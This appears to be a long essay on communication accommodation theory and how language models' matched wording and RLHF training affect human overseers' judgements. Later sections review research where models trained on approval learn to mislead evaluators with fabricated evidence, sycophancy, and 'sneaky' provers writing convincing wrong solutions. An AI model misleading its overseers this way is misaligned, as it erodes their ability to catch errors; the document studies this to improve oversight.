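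The accommodation strategy most relevant to explanations is interpretability, which means adjusting to what the listener can understand. A speaker might use more common words and simpler sentences, choose familiar topics or ask questions to check understanding. In discourse management, the speaker attends to what the listener wants from the conversation, for instance by letting the listener help choose the topic. Emotional expression covers reassurance and warmth.

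Interpersonal control concerns the roles people take in a conversation. A speaker can keep someone in a subordinate role, for example through interruptions and titles, or help free them from it. Giles and colleagues cite an observation that doctors mix jargon with vague, abstract statements, which can leave patients less certain about their condition and give doctors more control. Such a patient may find it hard to question the diagnosis.

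The same behaviour can serve several strategies. Giles notes that a speaker could simplify an explanation both to make it clearer and to remind a subordinate of her place. The wording alone does not show which strategy the speaker intended, so the listener has to guess.

### From noticing an adjustment to judging the speaker

A listener responds to the adjustment she notices, which may differ from what the speaker actually did. The theory calls a measurable change in behaviour objective accommodation and the participants' beliefs about such changes subjective accommodation. In studies by Thakerar and colleagues, high-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while low-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Measurements showed that their speech diverged, but both sides believed they were converging because each was adjusting to a stereotype of how the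 other's group talked.

Listeners can also miss convergence that has occurred. Black West Indian immigrants in a British city thought they were adopting the speech of local white people, and listeners could not tell recordings of the two groups apart. But white residents heard the immigrants as moving towards a working-class dialect that the residents themselves were trying to lose.

Next, the listener attributes a motive to the adjustment, and this affects how she evaluates the speaker. The table summarises examples from Gallois and colleagues.

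| | Listener sees a good intention | Listener sees outside pressure | Listener sees a bad intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | "Wants to be friends": positive | "The job requires it": less positive, or negative | "Is mocking my accent": negative |
| Divergence or maintenance | "Is reminding me that this is a second language": positive | "Never had the chance to learn our customs": less negative | "Looks down on me": negative |

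An experiment by Simard, Taylor and Giles supports this step. Listeners liked convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, but not when they thought the situation had forced it. They judged divergence more harshly when they blamed it on a lack of effort than when they blamed it on the situation. Social rules can matter more than convergence or the reasons listeners see for it. In job interviews, listeners judged speakers by whether they spoke as people should in an interview, rather than by whether they converged.

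Group membership biases these attributions too. People tend to credit members of their own group with good intentions and to attribute an outsider's good behaviour to circumstances. A manager who regards programmers as a separate and rather arrogant group may therefore give one of them little credit for avoiding jargon. Her evaluation then affects how willing she is to deal with him again and, if he seems typical of them, with other programmers.

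These steps lead the manager to a judgement of the speaker, but none requires working out whether the speaker's diagnosis of the fault is correct.

### One explanation in three wordings

Over-accommodation means adjusting more than the listener thinks fitting, and under-accommodation means adjusting less. Suppose a programmer has to tell the hospital manager why some appointments moved. He could make the same claims in any of these ways:

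| Wording | Her likely reaction |
|---|---|
| "The back end persisted timestamps in one tz and the view rendered them in another, so slots just after 00:00 fell under the previous date. Both now resolve to site-local." | He has made no allowance for her (under-accommodation) |
| "The system saved appointment times in one time zone and displayed them in another, so bookings just after midnight appeared on the previous day. It now uses the hospital's local time for both." | He has judged her knowledge about right |
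| "Time zones are confusing, aren't they? Your system saved times in one zone and showed them in another, so bookings just after midnight hopped back a day! Don't worry, I've made it use your hospital's own time for both." | He is talking down to her (over-accommodation) |

The labels depend on the listener. Another programmer might find the first version suitable, and an anxious manager might welcome the reassurance in the third. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, stress that no behaviour is inherently over- or under-accommodative. The manager's view of the programmer's motives also matters. If she believes he wrote the first version in a hurry during an emergency, she may forgive it, but if she thinks he wanted to discourage questions, she probably won't.

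The second version is also the easiest for her to check, because she can look for bookings just after midnight. But all three versions contain that clue, and all would be equally wrong if the real cause were something else.

### Speech to older people

Researchers have studied over-accommodation most fully in how younger people talk to older people. Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of older people in institutions, whatever the individuals' abilities. The nurses were adjusting to an idea of what old people are like, so less able residents found the baby talk nurturing, while residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning and irritating.

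Over-accommodation can be hard to suppress. Giles and colleagues report that it also occurred among home-care assistants who had been firmly told in training to avoid it. It can take a colder form, in which the younger speaker gives short orders and makes disparaging remarks. Researchers more often describe under-accommodation by older people towards younger ones, for example when an older person dwells on painful personal matters or dismisses what a younger one says.

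A programmer who writes for "non-technical people" in general may make the same mistake as the nurses. He might explain what a time zone is to a manager who has spent years scheduling video calls with hospitals abroad. She could resent the explanation even though she understood it.

The residents' reactions show how the speech made them feel, not how much they understood. A resident might dislike slow, simple instructions about her medicine but remember them better, or enjoy the nurse's warmth and still take the wrong dose. Researchers would have to test comprehension separately.

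### What the studies measured

In 2014, Soliz and Giles published the broadest quantitative review of this research up to 2010. They examined 149 articles from 1973 onwards and statistically combined results from 76, covering 18,382 participants, in a meta-analysis. They estimated how strongly behaviours such as non-accommodation and reluctant accommodation were associated with outcomes such as the quality of contact and how close people felt to each other.

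Associations like these are hard to interpret as effects of accommodation. One study of grandparents, for example, measured accommodation by asking grandchildren whether a grandparent had been respectful, affectionate, attentive and supportive. Grandchildren who feel close to a grandparent will tend to say yes, whether or not the grandparent's way of talking produced the closeness. Soliz and Giles also warned that the size of an effect may depend on how researchers measure accommodation.

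Experiments are more informative about cause. In one by Buller and Aune, a man spoke to fast and slow talkers either at their own speed or at a different one. When he matched their speed, they rated him as more intimate and were more likely to agree to his request for voluntary help. In a study of interviews, professional interviewers rated students as more competent when the students' speech rate and response times converged towards the interviewers'. These students may really have been more skilled at conversation, but that would be little evidence that their answers were correct.

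Researchers have also measured warmth, cooperativeness, trust and perceived effectiveness, and some studies link similar speech with being easier to understand. But the research mainly measures liking, trust and rapport, which do not show whether the listener judged the content correctly. If an explanation makes a manager like its author, she may become more willing to accept its claims, just as easy wording raised agreement with both right and wrong claims about climate change.

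An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity d' of 1 and no response bias, so that she accepts 69% of right outputs and 31% of wrong ones. An explanation in a style close to her own could affect her verdicts in either of the ways below, where a positive c again means a leaning towards acceptance:

| | d' | c | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
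|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 69% | 31% |
| She trusts the author more | 1.0 | 0.3 | 79% | 42% |
| She understands the content better | 1.3 | 0.0 | 74% | 26% |

In both cases, the overseer accepts more right outputs and might well report better rapport and understanding. Only her verdicts on wrong outputs show whether greater trust has made her worse at catching errors. Accommodation research gives good reason to expect that style affects how people feel about a speaker, but it does not establish which of these changes to expect in an overseer's verdicts.

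### Objections and replies

Giles and his colleagues have raised some of the most serious objections to the theory. By 1995 it had grown to 17 propositions, many with their own exceptions, and in 1998 Gallois and Giles wrote that the theory as a whole probably could not be tested at one time. They proposed that researchers develop smaller theories for particular settings. In 2005, Gallois and colleagues cut the propositions to 11 and left the finer detail to those smaller theories. This makes individual predictions easier to test, but a failed prediction may then count only against the smaller theory, not the general one.

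The theory can also explain almost any result after the fact, by saying that listeners who liked convergence saw a good intention in it and those who disliked it saw a bad one. In studies like the one by Simard and colleagues, researchers partly meet this objection by asking listeners about the speaker's motives as well as their own evaluations. A stricter test would be to predict which motive listeners will infer from the relationship between the groups and the rules of the setting. Gallois and colleagues say that specifying when each kind of non-accommodation will occur is an important task for research.

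A related difficulty is that the theory's definitions may make one of its principles circular. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) presents five of the theory's eleven principles, as revised by Giles, Edwards and Walther in 2023. According to one, well-calibrated accommodation improves rapport, mutual understanding and satisfaction, and poorly calibrated accommodation reduces them. If "well-calibrated" only means that the listener found the adjustment fitting, we would expect her to be satisfied too. The principle is more informative if researchers record what listeners expect before the conversation, or measure understanding with a test.

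Researchers have also used the word "accommodation" for different things. One study counted words, interruptions, pauses and laughs, while the study of grandparents asked about affection and respect. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers might reasonably doubt whether these measure the same thing. They collected about 500 questionnaire items from earlier work, sorted the best into ten categories and reduced them to a scale with six factors. They tested the scale on samples of 416, 398 and 356 people. It should make studies easier to compare, but it relies on people rating themselves or each other, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a well-adjusted explanation helps anyone catch errors.

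Other researchers study much the same behaviour under names such as mimicry, entrainment and linguistic alignment, and some of their accounts rely less on social motives. Giles and Gardikiotis grant that these accounts have merits and do not claim that accommodation theory should replace them. They argue that the theory's strength is in explaining the varied findings together, and they point to the range of languages, cultures and settings in which researchers have applied it. That range is good evidence that people adjust to one another almost everywhere, but weaker evidence for the theory's account of why.

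## Accommodation when the explainer is a machine

In accommodation theory, a speaker adjusts to a listener, who notices the adjustment, attributes a motive to it, and judges the speaker partly by that motive. Any of these steps could work differently when the speaker is a language model. Researchers have measured how far models and their users copy each other's wording, but they know much less about whether people see motives behind a machine's style. A few experiments have examined how matched wording affects understanding and trust. None of the studies described here required people to find errors in what the machine told them.

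Many of these researchers call convergence "linguistic alignment", which has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human preferences.

### How far language models copy their users

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had language models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations between two people, after at least five turns. The conversations came from collections of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared each generated reply with the original human reply and with a random one from the same collection. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on all three collections.

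For length and for function words (common words such as articles, pronouns and negations), they measured how similar a reply was to the turn before it:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the value for the reply and b the value for the preceding turn. If a manager writes 20 words and gets a reply of 30, the similarity in length is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. If the reply has 180 words, the similarity is 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. The researchers also checked how many of the reply's words and names also appeared in the preceding turn. The table gives the number of combinations in which the model converged significantly more than the comparison replies did.

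| Feature | More than random replies | More than human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Repeated words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Repeated names | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Function words | 44 of 48 on average | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the type of word |

Models clearly adapt to the text before them, but whether they adapt more than people do depends on the feature measured and on the people they are compared with. In the film scripts, the human replies matched the preceding line's function words hardly better than random replies did, so a model could easily exceed that level of matching. In the radio interviews, models matched the length of the preceding turn more closely than people did, even though a short interview question usually calls for a long answer.

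Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real use instead. The data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, with up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. Because both parties could now adjust, Blevins used a measure that separates them. For a reply by B to a message from A, it is

Conv(B → A) = P(B uses a feature | A has just used it) − P(B uses the feature)

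Suppose a model uses a negation in 40% of its replies overall, but in 61% of its replies to messages that contain one. Its score is 0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21. A positive score means convergence, and a negative score means divergence. The table gives the English results, along with scores from two collections of conversations between people.

| Who adjusts | Function words | Negations only | Common nouns |
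|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical support | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users for function words and three times as high for nouns. It also scored higher than they did in the other seven languages. Blevins concludes that models converge too much, while people treat a model much as they would another person.

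However, part of the gap may come from the length of the messages. The score can also be written as

Conv(B → A) = (share of A's messages without the feature) × (B's rate after messages with it − B's rate after messages without it)

Suppose a user and a model are both 20 percentage points more likely to use an article after a message that contains one than after one that doesn't. If 60% of the user's messages contain an article, the model's score is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. If 95% of the model's longer replies contain one, the user's score is only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, even though both respond equally strongly. The same problem affects the comparison with human conversations. In the English WildChat sample, a message and its reply together averaged about 430 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the technical support conversations.

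The gap in nouns may have a simpler explanation. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken window, the long reply will contain "landlord" and "window" whatever the model's style. Blevins kept mainly to nouns that have synonyms, so that each use would reflect a choice of word, but doing what the user asked still tends to involve repeating the user's nouns.

Blevins also studied only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently. There is strong evidence that models copy their users, but weaker evidence on how much more they copy than people do.

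Both studies measured copying, not adjustment to what the reader can understand. An agent that copies the hospital manager may write "appointments" because she did, without working out whether she knows what a time-zone conversion is. In *Humans Linguistically Align to their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too*, Ostrand and Berger (2024) propose that models store a profile of each user's language and use it to choose suitable words and sentences. They wrote that language models did not adapt to individual users at all, which the later measurements contradict. But they also wanted models to learn about a user gradually rather than copy the latest message, and Blevins found no consistent rise in convergence over a conversation.

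### How far people copy machines

Before modern language models, people tended to copy a computer's words more than another person's. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) had participants take turns with a partner naming pictures and choosing the picture the partner had named. Participants believed they were working with either a person or a computer, but all the partner's responses followed a script.

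According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026), most experiments of this kind use pictures with two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach", and count how often participants later choose the name their partner used. In the 2011 experiments, participants copied their partner's names more often when they thought the partner was a computer, in both typed and spoken dialogue. They also copied a computer presented as "basic" more often than one presented as "advanced", even though the two behaved identically.

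The difference between "basic" and "advanced" computers suggests that people copied to be understood. A computer that uses "coach" can evidently recognise that word, but a basic one might not recognise "bus". People do something similar with other people. Wu and Cai describe an experiment in which Mandarin speakers copied a child and a non-native adult more than a native adult.

If people copy computers because they believe computers are less capable, they should copy less as computers become more fluent. The WildChat users' scores fit this prediction because they were close to those of people talking to people, although message length complicates the comparison. Wu and Cai also cite Li (2025), a study of spoken dialogue in which people copied the same partner's sentence structures less when they believed it was artificial. Neither study varied how capable people thought a language model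 was, so neither tests the explanation directly.

People can also copy a partner's way of looking at things. Wu and Cai report experiments by Y. Zhang and Cai in which the partner consistently called a doctor "the white coat". Participants began describing other people by appearance too, for example a lawyer as "wearing a tie". They did this more with a child or a non-native speaker than with an adult native speaker.

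If an agent keeps calling the fault in the booking software a "time-zone error", the hospital manager may adopt the phrase and ask whether the time-zone error is fixed everywhere. She may then be less likely to ask what else could have moved the appointments. Nobody has tested whether evaluators narrow their questions this way.

### Reading a machine charitably

Beliefs about a partner's ability also affect how people read and listen. Wu and Cai describe experiments in which people heard implausible sentences, such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter", and reported what they thought the speaker meant. When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners more often assumed that a small word was missing and that the mother had given the candle to the daughter. People who think a partner is less competent put more effort into being understood when they speak and rely less on the partner's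 exact words when they listen.

Wu and Cai explain such corrections with Bayes' rule:

P(intended message | words) ∝ P(words | intended message) × P(intended message)

Suppose the agent writes that its code saves appointments in the doctor's time zone, although the hospital's would make more sense. Before reading this, the manager thought the code had a 95% chance of using the hospital's time zone and a 5% chance of using the doctor's. If she thinks the agent confuses the two words 5% of the time, a slip in the wording and a real fault in the code are equally likely, because 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95. If she thinks it confuses them 0.1% of the time, the chance of a slip in the wording falls from 50% to about 2%.

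A manager who thinks the agent writes clumsily may therefore correct an odd statement in her head and miss a real fault. If she thinks it writes precisely, she will take the statement literally and has good reason to investigate it.

Wu and Cai separate the belief that a partner's words reliably express what it means from the belief that it knows what it is talking about. An overseer probably does best to believe that a model's wording is precise but its claims may be false. The model's fluency gives her some reason to trust its wording, but it could also make her doubt its claims less.

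### Rival accounts of why style matters

Accommodation theory applies fully to machines only if readers see some motive behind a machine's style. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how people respond to computers, and some do not require people to see a motive.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers. Buckley McMahon's bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (2026), summarises an early experiment in which participants said that politeness did not apply to computers but behaved as though it did. People also preferred computer voices that suited their own degree of introversion or extroversion. If these reactions extend to explanations, a reader could like an agent more when it writes as she does, even if she would deny that it had intentions.

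Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod explain much of the copying in conversation as automatic priming, in which hearing an expression makes it easier to produce soon afterwards, whoever said it. In one study of phone calls to shops, people asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to leave out the "at". Beliefs about the partner did matter in the experiments by Branigan and colleagues, so priming cannot be the whole explanation.

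Some kinds of copying seem less sensitive to beliefs about the partner. In *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, Dunn and Cai (2025) studied unnecessary detail, such as "the blue square" when there is only one square. They report that participants in all three experiments included more of it when their partner did, about equally for computers and people. They suggest that people copy the level of detail largely automatically but choose names partly to be understood. Priming and beliefs about the partner could therefore affect different features of language.

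The social account and the limited-ability account differ most clearly in their predictions about fluent language models. *Who Accommodates Whom?* points out that a model's fluency should reduce the copying that comes from doubts about its ability. But if people respond to a computer as a kind of social partner, whatever they think of its ability, the copying could remain strong.

Users also differ in whether they see an AI system as the source of what it does or as a channel. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that this can affect their trust, and that agents complicate this because they can play several roles. If the hospital's agent writes warmly, a manager who sees it as the source may think it is being considerate, while one who sees it as a channel may think the developer made it friendly to sell more subscriptions. In accommodation research, listeners reacted less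 favourably to convergence when they thought the situation had forced it, and a manager who sees the warmth as a product feature might react the same way.

None of the studies described here asked readers why they thought a language model had adopted a certain style, so it remains untested whether readers who notice an adjustment attribute a motive to it. Matched wording could also affect readers who infer no motive, because familiar words are easier to read.

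### Whether matched wording changes understanding or trust

*The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations* reports the experiment closest to AI explanations. It tested whether people understand an explanation better when the explainer copies their words. Two groups talked online with an agent that explained a fixed set of causes and effects. The agent used the participant's own words in one group but not in the other, and a control group had no dialogue. The dataset, published in 2023, covers 179 participants.

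Participants then answered yes-or-no questions, filled in blanks and answered questions beginning with "what". Those with the matching agent remembered significantly more than either other group. They also did better on the yes-or-no questions, some of which required them to draw inferences from the explanation rather than repeat it.

This is better evidence of comprehension than a rating of clarity, but participants only had to learn what the agent told them. If one of the causes it gave had been false, participants with the matching agent might have noticed more easily because they understood the explanation better, or they might have learned the false cause more thoroughly.

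Other studies suggest that matching a user's language carries a risk. Ostrand and Berger cite experiments in which users found a system more competent when it matched their language, reported less mental effort and believed that its answers were more accurate. They treat these perceptions as reasons to build matching into language models, because people are unlikely to use a system that seems inaccurate or tiring. But an overseer benefits from believing that answers are more accurate only if they are. Ostrand and Berger acknowledge that too much adaptation could lead to over-reliance.

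Buckley McMahon tested trust and persuasion together, but with only 20 participants, many of them fellow students. Each participant had six debates of up to five minutes with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, on topics such as whether the driving age should be 21 worldwide. In three debates the agent matched the participant's language, and in the other three it used a different style. It always argued against the participant's position or, if the participant was neutral, challenged their arguments. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, except for the change of opinion towards the agent's side, which is in points out of 100.

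| | Matched style | Different style | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.08 | 2.79 | 0.218 |
| Change of opinion | 5.67 | 7.20 | 0.970 |
| "Communicated similar to me" | 2.95 | 2.42 | 0.250 |
| "I understood the system's arguments" | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.028 |
| "Mentally demanding" | 2.11 | 2.74 | 0.032 |

The differences in trust and persuasion were not significant. Participants found the matching agent easier to understand and less demanding, but these were 2 of the 11 ratings that Buckley McMahon compared, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The agents also differed in more than wording because, under its instructions, the contrasting agent could write as an analyst or a policy adviser to make its style sound natural. This may have made it seem more expert.

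The matching agent reused about twice as large a share of participants' words as the other agent, but participants did not rate it as significantly more similar to themselves. They may still have noticed the copying, since a test with 20 people can miss a small difference in ratings. But if readers often miss such copying, any effect it has on their verdicts probably comes from making the explanation easier to read rather than from motives they attribute to the machine.

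### What carries over to overseers

The cognitive part of accommodation theory applies best to machine explainers. People adjust their words to what they think a machine can understand, and they seem to learn more from an explanation that uses their own words. The social part is harder to apply. The Welsh learners and Flemish students described earlier diverged from speakers who seemed hostile to their group, but a language model has no evident group of its own and can write in almost any style its instructions specify. Readers may still place it in a group, such as "machines" or the products of a company they dislike, but the accommodation studies described here did not test how that affects their verdicts.

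A model's convergence is also weaker evidence about its intentions than a person's. A programmer who avoids jargon has made some effort to consider his reader. In experiments by Blevins and colleagues, models trained only to predict text generally converged more than models further trained to follow instructions, except in how often they repeated names. The researchers suggest that prediction training teaches a model to stay close to the text it receives. Such copying is not evidence that the explanation suits the reader, and training on human approval can also teach a model to agree with users.

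A model can also tailor its wording to each of millions of readers at once. Suppose three overseers vote on an output, and each would accept a wrong one 31% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts it 23% of the time. A programmer who writes one explanation for all three might match one overseer's style and raise that overseer's rate to 42%, as in the earlier example of greater trust. The majority's rate would then rise to 28%. A model that writes a separate version for each overseer could raise all three rates to 42%, and the majority's rate to 38%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why adding overseers may offer less protection when each receives a personalised explanation.

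The rival accounts make different predictions about evaluators. An experimenter could describe the same agent as "basic" to some evaluators and "advanced" to others. Separately, she could tell some of them that a software setting had matched the explanation to their wording.

| Account | Agent described as "basic" | Readers told that a setting matched the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic priming | Evaluators copy its words as much as before | Evaluators copy as much as before |
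| Belief that the partner is limited | They copy more and excuse more odd statements as slips | Little change |
| Social rules applied without reflection | No clear prediction | Goodwill towards the agent persists |
| Motives attributed to a source | No clear prediction | Goodwill fades, or moves to the developer |

The most important prediction for oversight is about how accommodation affects error detection, and no study described here has tested it. Familiar wording could make an explanation easier to check, but it could also make the explanation seem accurate to readers who haven't checked it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the explanation contains something the reader can test.

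Researchers could test the effect of matched wording by having managers describe software faults in their own words and then judge proposed fixes, half of them wrong. The explanation of each fix would use either the manager's terms or synonyms, with or without a test the manager could run. If this reasoning is right, matched wording will help managers tell correct fixes from wrong ones when the explanation includes a test. Without a test, it will only make them more willing to approve fixes.

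## How training on human approval shapes explanations

Developers often use evaluators' verdicts to train the next version of a model, so when evaluators approve of an explanation, later versions tend to produce more like it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

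Two of the studies below measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after training, which is close to real oversight. Most of the later work is theoretical or used language models as readers instead of people.

### Rising approval with flat accuracy

Suppose a coding agent gets 60 of every 100 fixes right, and training never changes that rate. At first, its explanations sound confident for 80% of the right fixes and 30% of the wrong ones. The hospital manager who reviews the fixes can't judge the code, so she accepts 90% of those with confident explanations and 40% of those with hesitant ones.

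Confident wording raises a fix's chance of approval from 40% to 90%, while correcting a broken fix without changing the wording doesn't raise it at all. Training on the overseer's verdicts therefore rewards the agent only for sounding confident.

| | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right fixes (of 100) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right fixes that sound confident | 80% | 90% | 100% |
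| Wrong fixes that sound confident | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance that a confident-sounding fix is right | 80% | 66% | 60% |
| Fixes accepted (of 100) | 70 | 81 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 66 | 61 | 58 |
| d' | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.28 |

The manager's verdicts have become less accurate, as they did earlier with an agent that sounded equally confident whether it was right or wrong. A developer who tracked only approval would still conclude that the agent had improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

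Real evaluators catch some errors, so better work also earns more approval. Training then improves both the work and the wording, and how much it improves each depends partly on which is easier for the model to change. On a task at the limit of the model's ability, the wording may well be easier. Crowdworkers rated assertive text more highly, which would push training toward changing the wording.

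The loop harms oversight only if the tricks that raise the reward model's score also work on people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies mostly found tricks that people could easily spot, such as barely readable summaries that scored well on an automatic measure. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF also produces errors that people accept.

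### Evaluators before and after RLHF

In the question-answering task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but hardly have read all of it in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model produced each output.

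Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The table gives results before and after training. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

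| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Incorrect verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

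These figures also allow a rough estimate of which outputs gained approval. If the share of correct outputs had stayed exactly the same, then

change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in incorrect verdicts) / 2

change in right outputs accepted = (change in approval − change in incorrect verdicts) / 2

both counted per 100 outputs. For programming, the results are (14.3 + 14.4)/2 = 14.35 and (14.3 − 14.4)/2 = −0.05, so virtually all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward for question answering, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one.

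Training the model on human approval therefore seems to have made evaluators worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, as well as more inclined to accept programs. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If they accepted right programs as often as before, their sensitivity (d') fell by about 0.5.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Errors became harder to catch because the outputs had changed. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards it invented more plausible evidence, such as economic statistics, and contradicted itself less often when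 arguing for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. The model also made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

The programming experiment did not train directly on human approval, but its reward was a fairly good proxy. Passing the two simple tests correlated 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

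The models had about seven billion parameters and were much weaker than current ones. Developers now also train models on many tasks where correctness can be checked automatically, which should weaken the loop on those tasks. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so it is unclear how a specialist with an hour would have done.

### Agreement, warmth and persuasion

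Training can also reward an explanation for pleasing its reader. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues list it, along with assertiveness and length, among the qualities that lead people to approve flawed answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A manager who says she suspects a time-zone error could get an explanation that confirms her suspicion, whatever the agent found.

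Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write more warmly. The warmer models made more factual errors and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The training didn't use human approval as a reward, so the study doesn't directly show the effects of training on approval. But if evaluators prefer warm explanations, training on their judgements could also cause these problems.

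In experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. The participants were forming opinions rather than looking for errors, but a hospital manager who takes specific detail as a sign of knowledge would be vulnerable to the same method.

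### Training explanations to be easy to check

Training can also reward explanations for helping a reader find errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, and they hoped that solutions legible to the small model would also be legible to people.

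The procedure requires problems with known answers. It runs in rounds:

1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions from the prover and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions that are incorrect and convince it.
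3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data, and start the next round with a fresh verifier and prover.

Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward was

+s if s > 0 and the solution fits the role

−s if s > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

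−1 if s ≤ 0

The prover can't earn a positive reward for persuasion alone, because a convincing wrong solution lowers its reward in the helpful role. The verifier also learns from errors that fooled earlier verifiers, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. In the invented example, by contrast, the manager never found out which confident explanations had misled her.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. When the researchers trained the prover only to reach correct answers, its accuracy rose sharply, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier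 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the initial model, which had learned from human-written maths, and its solutions were as legible as that model's, but no more so. Training for correctness alone had made solutions less legible, and the prover-verifier procedure prevented that loss.

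The model trained for legibility as well as correctness kept only about half of the performance gain, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A later paper reports 60% accuracy for this model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that flaws hidden from a small model are also harder for people to see. But this result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

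They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a high score from a reward model. With enough training, the prover learned to exploit the verifier, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting errors generally delayed this drop, but in the same flawed pilot, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

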